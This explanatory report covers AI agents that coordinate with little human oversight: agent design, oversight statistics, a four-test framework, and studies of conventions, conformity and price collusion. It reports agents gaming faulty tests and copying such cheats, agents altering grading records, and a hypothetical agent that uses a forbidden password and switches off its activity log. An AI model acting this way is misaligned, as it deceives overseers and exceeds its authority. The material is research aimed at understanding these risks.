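# AI systems that coordinate among themselves with little human involvement

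## AI agents, the people they work for, and human oversight

Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study scenarios in which AI agents come to organise their work with one another, keep that organisation going as individual agents come and go, and leave people with little real say over the result. The agents in these scenarios do not aim to harm people or take power from them. The scenarios build on ordinary facts about how agents run, whom they act for and how people supervise them.

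### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. For example, a chatbot can advise someone on which printer toner to buy, while an agent can also buy it by opening the supplier's website, comparing prices, filling in the order form and paying.

Most of these agents are built on a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. The model produces only text, and software called scaffolding turns that text into action. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The scaffolding gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes a plan and then a command, such as one to search a supplier's catalogue. The scaffolding carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model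 then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished or something stops it.

Definitions of "AI agent" differ on whether human oversight must be limited. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition, and counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt include limited human oversight in the definition. A coding assistant whose user approves every command is an agent under Anthropic's definition but hardly one under theirs. The broader definition is more useful for discussing oversight because it leaves open how much oversight there is.

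The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal, a term from the law of agency. In the toner example, the principal is the firm that pays, and the employee who typed the request speaks for the firm.

### Runs, budgets and contexts

A run is one continuous execution of the loop, from the first instruction to the last step. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do, starts six separate runs for each of its test tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the agent in each run works through many steps, within limits on time and tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

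A run's budget is the limit on the time, tokens or money that the agent may use before the scaffolding stops it. Running an agent to order toner might cost a few cents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

The context is the text the model can read at a given step. It contains the instructions, the model's own earlier output and the results from its tools. Its maximum size is called the context window. Reid and colleagues warn that as the window fills, an agent may lose track of earlier instructions or the overall goal.

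People speak of an agent's "life" ending with its run because the scaffolding drops the agent's context at that point. In the usual set-up, the model does not change while it works, so only the context holds what the agent has learned during the run, such as that the usual supplier is out of stock or that a rival offered ten percent off. The model still exists and may be serving thousands of other runs at that moment, but this information is not in their contexts.

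Anything the agent put outside its context, such as a file, an email or a placed order, remains after the run ends. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that keep a memory of past interactions from agents that start fresh each time. That memory is typically stored text that the scaffolding feeds into the next run. This is much like an office that hires a different temp every day and has each one read the notes on the desk, so Tuesday's temp can use a discount offered on Monday if Monday's temp wrote it down.

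### Three ways agents come to work together

In the simplest arrangement, one agent directs others. A manager asks for a briefing on three possible sites for a new office. The agent that receives the request starts one agent to look up rents, another to work out commuting times and a third to check planning rules, then merges their answers into one document. Reid and colleagues call the directing agent an orchestrator and the others delegates, and they note that the delegates generally do not see the full task. The delegates' principal is still the manager's firm, even though all their instructions come from another agent.

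Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its offices in 2025, choosing the stock, setting prices and trying to make a profit. The machine lost money in the first month, partly because the agent kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost. For a second round, Anthropic used newer models and better oversight tools, and added a second agent, called the "CEO", to supervise the shop. Results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also ordered live fish.

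Agents working for different principals also deal with each other. A tenant's agent asks a plumbing firm for a visit on Thursday morning. The firm's booking agent offers Friday, or Thursday at a higher price, and after a few messages they settle on Thursday afternoon. The two principals want different things, and neither can inspect the other's agent. Reid and colleagues' guide covers only agents controlled by a single organisation, because agents from different organisations may have no common communication rules or supervisor.

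Agents can also work together without exchanging messages if they share an environment, meaning any place that several agents can read and write, such as a file store, a website or a market. Suppose a company's personnel, IT and finance departments have each set up an agent. The personnel agent adds a new employee to the staff database. An hour later, the IT agent finds the entry during its regular check of the database and creates an email account. That night, the finance agent finds the entry and the email address and sets up the salary payments. Both can act on the entry even if the personnel agent stopped running long before. According to Reid and colleagues, many real deployments look like this, with departments independently putting their agents into the same environment.

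One system can combine all of these. For example, an orchestrator may delegate work to agents that keep their notes in a shared folder, and one of those agents may spend its whole run negotiating with another company's agent.

### Four acts of human oversight

Human oversight is people's practical ability to see what agents do, understand it, and change or stop it. People exercise it by setting the task, approving steps before the agent takes them, watching the work, and intervening. When a step needs approval, the agent stops and waits for an answer, whereas a person intervenes without being asked.

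Any of the four can shrink while the other three stay the same. Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to buy its supplies, and the practice manager starts by doing everything in the second column below. Each row then changes only one of these acts.

| Act | In full | After it has shrunk | What the manager still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Asks for 40 boxes of medium gloves from the usual supplier, for under $300 | Asks the agent to "keep us stocked"; the agent picks the goods, amounts and dates | Approves every order, reads the agent's log, cancels orders |
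| Approving steps | Confirms the product, the basket and the payment | Lets any order under $500 go through without a question | Names the goods and the price limit, reads the log, cancels orders |
| Watching | Follows the log while the agent searches and compares | Sees only the final basket and its total | Names the goods, confirms the payment, cancels orders |
| Intervening | Halts the agent in mid-search, or cancels an order the next day | Has nothing left to halt or cancel: the agent finishes in seconds and the supplier makes every order final | Names the goods, confirms the payment, reads the log |

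Records of real use also show that one kind of oversight can fall while another rises. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users turn this off in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the figure is above 40% by a user's 750th session. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and its next stop. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruption counts do not measure how closely people watch in between. On complex tasks, Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

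Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to either the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each user message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average rose to about 16 when the agent also made most of the planning decisions. These findings rely on a model's reading of the transcripts, so the percentages are rough.

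### How widely people use agents in late 2026

Large companies are much more likely than smaller ones to be scaling up AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reported the results of McKinsey's annual survey in August, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were doing so, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In a November survey by the business services company Genpact, 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly and consistently, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). The gap between the surveys is smaller than it looks, because a company with one working agent in one department can truthfully report having agents in production.

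Use by individuals has grown faster. OpenAI's agent Codex began as a tool for programmers, but by June it had more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them other kinds of office worker, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active users grew more than fivefold over the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more Codex agents at once at some point in a given week.

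Companies differ on how much they let agents do without a person's approval. The news site VentureBeat asked firms with autonomous agents whether they let some changes go into their live systems after only automated checks. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reported that 56% in August either already did so or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may be partly due to differences in who responded.

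Measured by time, agents usually work unaided for only short stretches. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. These figures are almost a year old and cover only sessions in which a person was interacting with the agent.

The more common measure is the size of the task. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*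 (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR had them design tests for its own research, its staff found none of the designs good enough to use.

Agents do worse on everyday assignments than on METR's tasks. OpenAI tracked its own researchers' use of agents for *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). From March to October, the share of jobs that agents completed without any human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for jobs of four to eight hours. The investor Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal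 also reports, estimated how long a real task can be for an agent to succeed 80% of the time. Using data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published about their own staff's work, Naam arrived at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives times 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

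## What it means for AI agents to coordinate on their own

In this scenario, agents coordinate, their coordination sustains itself, humans have become less involved in it, and no agent is hostile. Each of these four conditions can serve as a test of a real or imagined system. All four are matters of degree, and most systems meet some easily and others barely or not at all.

### The four tests

Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another, so that the group does what its members would not do separately. If a thousand shopping agents read the same weather forecast and each buys its user an umbrella, they are acting alike but not coordinating, because each would have bought one anyway. One way to measure coordination is to hide the agents' actions from each other and see how much the result changes. The umbrella sales would stay the same, but a tenant's agent and a plumber's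 agent could no longer agree on a time for a visit.

This check can miss coordination between copies of the same model. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe how an agent might cooperate with a near-copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same decision. This still counts as coordination, even though the two exchange nothing, because each acts on what it expects of the other. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) goes further and argues that it is unclear whether AI agents will strictly distinguish themselves from others.

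Coordination is self-sustaining if it continues after other agents have replaced its members, without any person renewing it. One test is whether it would continue if everyone forgot about it. A team of agents that writes one briefing and stops would fail, because someone has to ask for the next briefing. The personnel, IT and finance agents that set up each new employee would do better if a timer started them every night and the firm's bank paid the bill automatically, because they would keep running unless someone stopped them. A group does better on this test the longer it lasts and the more replacements it survives, including a switch to a different model. Even a group that lasted for decades could fall far short of what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which could keep running and multiplying if all people died.

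Human involvement has fallen if people do less than before to set the agents' tasks, approve their steps, watch them and intervene, or if they no longer understand what they are looking at. This test applies to the coordination as a whole, which matters most when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They warn that once agents from several organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation can control. Ten companies could each watch their own agent closely while nobody watched what the ten agents did together. The agents' messages might also drift into forms that people cannot read, which would weaken oversight without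 anyone deciding to reduce it.

An agent is hostile if it aims to harm people or take power from them. A group fails the test of being mostly non-hostile if its coordination depends on hostile agents. A group of a thousand agents with one hostile member still passes if the other 999 would carry on in the same way without it. An agent that sets out to harm people because its principal told it to is also hostile, so the scenario excludes a criminal's team of hacking agents.

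### Automation, collusion, takeover and malfunction

In ordinary automation, people control how the machines coordinate. The robots in an automated warehouse give way to one another by following rules that engineers wrote and can rewrite. If those engineers left and nobody else knew how to change the rules, the warehouse would be closer to a system that coordinates on its own, even if the robots behaved as before.

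Collusion is coordination that serves the agents' tasks or interests against their principals' intentions or the rules they operate under. It can occur without much loss of human control. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that this raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. They treat this as collusion, but the stations' owners could still switch the algorithms off. Agents can also organise work as their principals wish but in a way that nobody can later change, which fits the scenario without being collusion.

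A planned AI takeover differs from non-hostile coordination in what the agents aim at. The results might look similar for a while, since in both cases people could no longer change what the agents were doing. But agents planning a takeover would resist correction, while a non-hostile agent would generally stop if someone told it to. With non-hostile agents, it would be hard to know which of many agents to tell, and what else would break when it stopped.

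Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue that AI agents can produce unwanted behaviour when many of them interact, even if each does what its principal wants. This differs from a malfunction, in which some part fails to do what its makers built it for. If an agent orders 4,000 boxes of gloves for a dental practice that asked for 40, fixing the agent solves the problem. When agents coordinate on their own, every agent may be working properly, which would leave no faulty agent to fix.

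### Where the scenario fits among multi-agent failures

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives match.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to achieve it together. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one model on US driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Either convention works well if everyone follows it, but when the two models shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes. Models without this training failed in only two.

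Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. The term covers wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark called GovSim, in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

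Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. In the classic case, firms that should compete agree in secret to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues extend the term to agents whose interests do not clash, when people still have reason to prevent them from cooperating. For example, an agent that checks another agent's work might let the other agent's mistakes through.

Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, whereas the agents in the scenario cooperate well. Collusion is closer, and the scenario qualifies whenever the principals or the rules forbid the agents to coordinate. But people might welcome every step. Suppose the agents of a bakery chain, its flour mills and its haulage firms work out a delivery timetable over several years, and all the companies are pleased with the savings. Then the chain decides to bake during the day instead of at night. It discovers that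 nobody at any of the companies knows how the timetable works, and that whenever someone edits one delivery, the agents change it back because the other deliveries depend on it. The agents have done what their principals asked, so none of the three categories describes the problem.

The same survey also lists seven risk factors, and one of them, "emergent agency", fits the bakery better. It covers groups that acquire abilities or goals that no member has. For example, agents might come to rely on one another so much that the group acts to preserve itself, although no single agent would. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion speculative, and as of early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents.

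### Four hard cases

The lead agent and the three others that prepare the briefing on office sites clearly coordinate, but their coordination ends with the briefing. The manager sees little of the work but chose the task and will read the result. The lead agent could instead produce a new briefing every week, leave notes for its successor and choose for itself which sites to cover. If the manager then left the company, the briefings would keep arriving in an inbox that nobody opened. That group would pass all four tests and do no harm beyond wasting some money, so passing them does not by itself make a system dangerous.

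Writing on AI agents often cites as a precedent the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which summarises the official report by two US market regulators, says a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

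The crash shows at most weak coordination among the programs. They reacted to one another through prices and volumes, and SIPRI cites the crash as a case of escalating interactions between algorithms. But Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The firms that acted as go-betweens, buying in order to resell, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sell order for 75,000. On this account, the huge sale overwhelmed the market's limited capacity. Hammond and colleagues classify the crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics, not under any of their three kinds of failure.

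The crash was clearly not self-sustaining, because prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Human involvement fell almost to nothing for a few minutes because events moved too fast for anyone to follow, but a person had chosen the selling program. According to MarketWatch's summary, the same company had combined manual and automated trading for an earlier sale of at least this size, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time, it sold that many in 20 minutes. After the market closed, people cancelled over 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Human intervention did not always help. Many trading firms' systems had paused and left staff to decide whether to keep trading, and so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had no buyers above a penny.

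The idea of the self-owning taxi comes from Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer and former Google engineer. According to Duivestein (2014), in *The Future of Money*, Hearn spoke at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on August 23, 2013, about machines that use Bitcoin to do business for themselves. BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* describes a driverless car that would bid for passengers on an online exchange and spend its earnings on fuel, insurance and maintenance. It would hire human programmers to improve its software and test each update on half of its pick-ups before adopting it. Cars with money to spare would pool it to order new ones from a factory, and each new car would pay its "parents" a share of its profits until it had repaid the debt. Hearn calls this a thought experiment and does not assume that the cars are self-aware.

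A single such taxi would be a business without an owner, and would fail the coordination test. A fleet would pass in part, because the cars pool their money even though they compete for passengers. The fleet does best on the self-sustaining test, because new cars replace those that go bankrupt without anyone having to decide that this should continue. Many people would still work for the fleet, but as paid suppliers. People could also see a good deal of how it works because, as Hearn points out, a computer can prove to others what software it is running. Changing anything would be much harder without an owner to give the orders, although a city could still ban the cars or tow them away.

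David Bailey, a car industry expert at Aston Business School, told the BBC that large fleets would buy and build more cheaply and drive self-owned cars out of business. Hearn also expected big companies to dominate. They may well be right. If so, the self-owned taxi is a poor forecast, but it is still a useful test case. Andrew Critch's "production web" applies a similar idea to whole companies that supply one another.

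The last case is a wholesaler whose purchasing, stock and delivery agents send three employees 400 proposals a day. The employees approve them all unread. This arrangement formally fails the test of being self-sustaining, because nothing happens until somebody clicks, but the employees exercise almost no judgment when they do. They still have some power, since the agents' work would stop within a day if all three went on strike.

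Human involvement has fallen sharply at this firm, even though its records show a person approving every order. The staff could start reading the orders again, but after two years of approving them unread, they might no longer recognise a bad one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities that overseers need. Even alert people may defer to a machine. Hammond and colleagues recount how a US missile defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board, after its operators had a minute to override it and decided to trust it.

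| Case | Do the agents coordinate? | Is it self-sustaining? | Has human involvement fallen? | Is it free of hostile agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent and three others writing one briefing | Yes | No, it ends with the briefing | Partly: the manager still sets the task and reads the result | Yes |
| Flash crash of 2010 | Weakly, through prices and volumes | No, a five-second pause broke it | Almost completely, but only for minutes | Yes, as far as the programs go |
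| Fleet of self-owning taxis | Partly: they pool money but compete for passengers | Yes, if the idea works | Mostly: people can see the software but have no owner to change it | Yes |
| Firm whose staff approve everything unread | Yes | Nearly, though a strike would stop it | Almost completely, despite full records of approval | Yes |

### Hostile intent and harmful effect

Whether an agent is hostile depends on its aims, not on the damage it does. By this test, no case in the table involves a hostile agent, including the one in which share prices fell to a penny. The program that sold the 75,000 contracts in that case aimed only to sell them.

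It is difficult to find out what an agent aims at. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" and "competing" to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying that agents have human-like intentions. Hammond and colleagues suggest speaking of an agent's goals only where this helps to predict what it will do. On that view, claims about hostility are predictions that people can test. For example, a group of agents that manage irrigation for the farms in a valley might pump so much groundwater that a village's wells run dry. Someone could then offer them river water at the same price. The dry wells were a side effect if the agents switch, but the harm itself may have been the aim if they refuse and keep emptying the wells. Investigators can also run a copy of the same agent many times under different conditions, which they cannot do with a human suspect.

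The villagers have no water in either case. But what the agents wanted affects what to do next, because a cheaper source of water solves the problem only if they wanted water.

Agents that knowingly break a rule to finish a task are harder to classify. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), a study of the message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised in 2026, separates how well a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are accurate and whether it stays within its authority. An agent that breaks a rule exceeds its authority, but it can do so without any hostile aim. For example, an agent that needs last year's sales figures for a report might find another department's password in a shared folder and use it, although its instructions forbid this. The agent has done something wrong, and its principal may be liable, but the agent still counts as non-hostile because it was not trying to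 hurt anyone or gain power over them.

Now suppose the agent also switches off the activity log so that its supervisor will not stop it before the report is done. An agent that disables oversight is aiming to take power from people, even if only as a means, so it fails the hostility test at least in part. This is true even if the agent only wants to finish the report and would have left the log on had the supervisor posed no threat to that. Excusing the agent for that reason would excuse almost any seizure of power for a harmless purpose. The size of the failure depends on how much control people lose and for how long.

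Some of the agents that Simon describes are borderline by this standard, because they tried to alter the records they expected to be graded on. Others declined to join in or challenged their peers, so a single verdict for the whole group would be a mistake.

A group of agents might also act as if it were hostile when none of its members is. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that agents which each behave well can drift together towards outcomes that audits of single agents do not reveal. It derives this from a theory of how models acquire goals, and does not measure how often it happens. Hammond and colleagues give the example of moderation bots on a large social network that steadily shift the political views of its users. Someone inspecting the bots one at a time would find some increasing engagement and others filtering out unpopular posts, as their makers intended. Such a case would still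 belong to the scenario, because no agent in it is hostile.

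## How agents come to act together without being told to

Agents can end up acting together even if nobody has told them to. They may settle on a convention, copy one another, respond to the same incentives, or favour agents that resemble them. Researchers have run experiments on all four.

### Conventions

A convention is a way of acting that each agent follows because it expects the others to. When a phone call drops, for example, it does not matter which person calls back, as long as only one does.

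In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could see how its last five games had gone, but its instructions did not mention a larger group, and nothing rewarded the group as a whole for agreeing.

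Agents rarely matched at first. Then one letter became the most common, and by round 15 every agent was choosing it. This happened with three of the four models, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, at about the same speed.

Each agent has to do very little for a shared name to emerge. In a version of the game with only two names, agents repeated their choice 99.4% of the time after a match in their first game and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Each match therefore makes the matched name more likely to come up in another agent's next game.

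Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on some of the ten letters more often than others, even though individual agents showed no preference in their first game. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this. Once a group had agreed on a letter, it kept using that letter indefinitely unless the researchers added enough agents that always gave a different one. The number of added agents needed depended on the letter.

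The points gave these agents a reason to match. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied agents without that incentive in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Each agent supported one of two options, "k" or "z", and each group started evenly split. The researchers picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. There was no right answer, no score and no memory of earlier rounds. The journal *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

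In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs. The weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, never did.

### The pull of the majority

A single number explains most of the difference between these models. Let m be the average opinion, counting each agent for k as +1 and each agent for z as −1. If 40 of 50 agents support k, then m is (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6. For nine of the ten models, the chance that the next agent chooses k came close to

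P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, and β measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. An agent with β = 0 is equally likely to choose either side, and one with a very large β always joins the larger side.

Suppose again that 80% of the agents support k. With β = 0.8, the next agent chooses k only 72% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 1.5, it chooses k 86% of the time, so the majority tends to grow.

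The group is in balance when the next agent's expected opinion equals the average opinion. The expected opinion is P − (1 − P), which works out as tanh(βm), so balance requires

m = tanh(βm)

With β = 0.8, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. With β = 1.5, an even split is still a solution, but even the smallest lead for either side grows until m reaches about +0.86 or −0.86, where 93% of the agents are on the same side. The pattern changes at β = 1. Physicists use the same equation to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

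Even with β = 1.5, a few agents usually disagree at any moment. A small group will soon reach full agreement by chance, but a large group could take practically forever. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that quick, full agreement requires a β above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 1.2 for ten agents, 2.0 for 50 and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so the pull weakened even though larger groups needed a stronger one. The models did about equally well at simple counting however long the list was, so miscounting does not seem to explain the drop. The estimated limit for full agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When the researchers let groups split wherever agents disagreed, a group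 of 150 Llama agents split repeatedly until the subgroups were small enough to stay together.

These models are now more than two years old. The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test, so today's models may well coordinate in much larger groups. But *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the effect of group size on a simple coordination game was non-linear and depended on the model.

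Most real choices are between options that mean something, unlike a choice between two arbitrary letters. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 pairs of opinions on topics such as social justice and environmental policy. To represent the model's own preference, they added a term h to the formula, changing βm to β(m + h). If β is large and h is small, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would not otherwise choose.

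Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents that started evenly split between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex always settled on self-identification. Groups that started with 90% favoring biological sex almost always kept that choice. Adding 35 agents that never changed position switched a group's choice, and the switch lasted after the researchers removed them. But on renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the preference was so strong that adding 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

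The researchers call the stuck groups "misaligned", meaning that each group has ended up opposite to the position it would reach if it started evenly split. This may or may not be bad for people.

None of these agents had to act on its choice. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the *Science Advances* results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not that agents can already work together on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*).

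### Imitation

Agents also copy behavior from each other that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code that gave the wrong answer just for that test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

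Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

A single accepted cheat in the file more than doubled the share of Luna agents that cheated, from 44% to 96%. Among GPT-4.1 agents the share went up from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra agents, 17% of whom cheated without such an example, did so 58% of the time with one. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. That result may not hold for Claude models in general, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

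A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid describes this cheating as spontaneous, but traces it to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. The instructions therefore led to the first cheating, which then spread through the shared file.

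An accepted cheat shows other agents how to pass the test and suggests that cheating is allowed. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat and the reviewer's verdict still cheated. Permission matters, but many agents will use a method that works even if it hasn't been approved.

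Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the cheat carried no label, only 20% of agents cheated after a teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat before the message.

Cheating also spread when agents could see only a few others. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

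The habit did not last well, though. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, even with nothing new to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first had seen an empty file. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Cheating would probably last longer if old examples stayed in view. Vaid leaves open what happens when an accepted cheat enters a lasting shared memory.

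All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results provide little evidence about how often a first cheat occurs in ordinary work.

### Incentives without messages

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects that undercutting the others would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion.

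Suppose two sellers set their prices every week. Each earns C a week if both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns D that week. The other seller then cuts its price for good, and from then on each earns only P a week. A seller values a dollar of next week's profit at δ dollars this week, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient sellers.

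Keeping the price high is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

With C = 10, D = 15 and P = 4, the threshold for δ is 5/11, or about 0.45. A seller with δ = 0.5 gets more by keeping its price high (20) than by undercutting (19). With δ = 0.4, it gets more by undercutting (17.7) than by keeping its price high (16.7). Both sellers have to be patient enough for prices to stay high, because either can start the price war.

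Sellers also have to notice when a rival undercuts them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition and extends it to sellers that detect an undercut only some of the time. If a seller knows its rival will notice only half the time, the seller's threshold in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.63.

Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, had reached high prices in simulated markets before researchers turned to language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Fish and colleagues, who say they were the first to test whether language models would do the same without being told to collude. Their GPT-4 agents quickly reached high prices.

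Keppo and colleagues then used a DeepSeek model to test how easily such collusion breaks down. The agents' instructions included δ but did not explain how demand worked. Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled at an average price of $1.80, between the competitive price of $1.47 and the monopoly price of $1.92. Two agents with δ = 0 settled at the competitive price. A patient agent facing an impatient one ended up only 10% above it, and two agents with unequal access to price data only 7% above it.

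Adding sellers had mixed effects. With three sellers, prices were 36% above $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. They were 11% above it with four and 3% above it with five. But the competitive price should fall as sellers are added. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates that it is $1.33 for four sellers in the same simulated market. Keppo and colleagues' four sellers charged about 23% more than that, about the same markup as with two.

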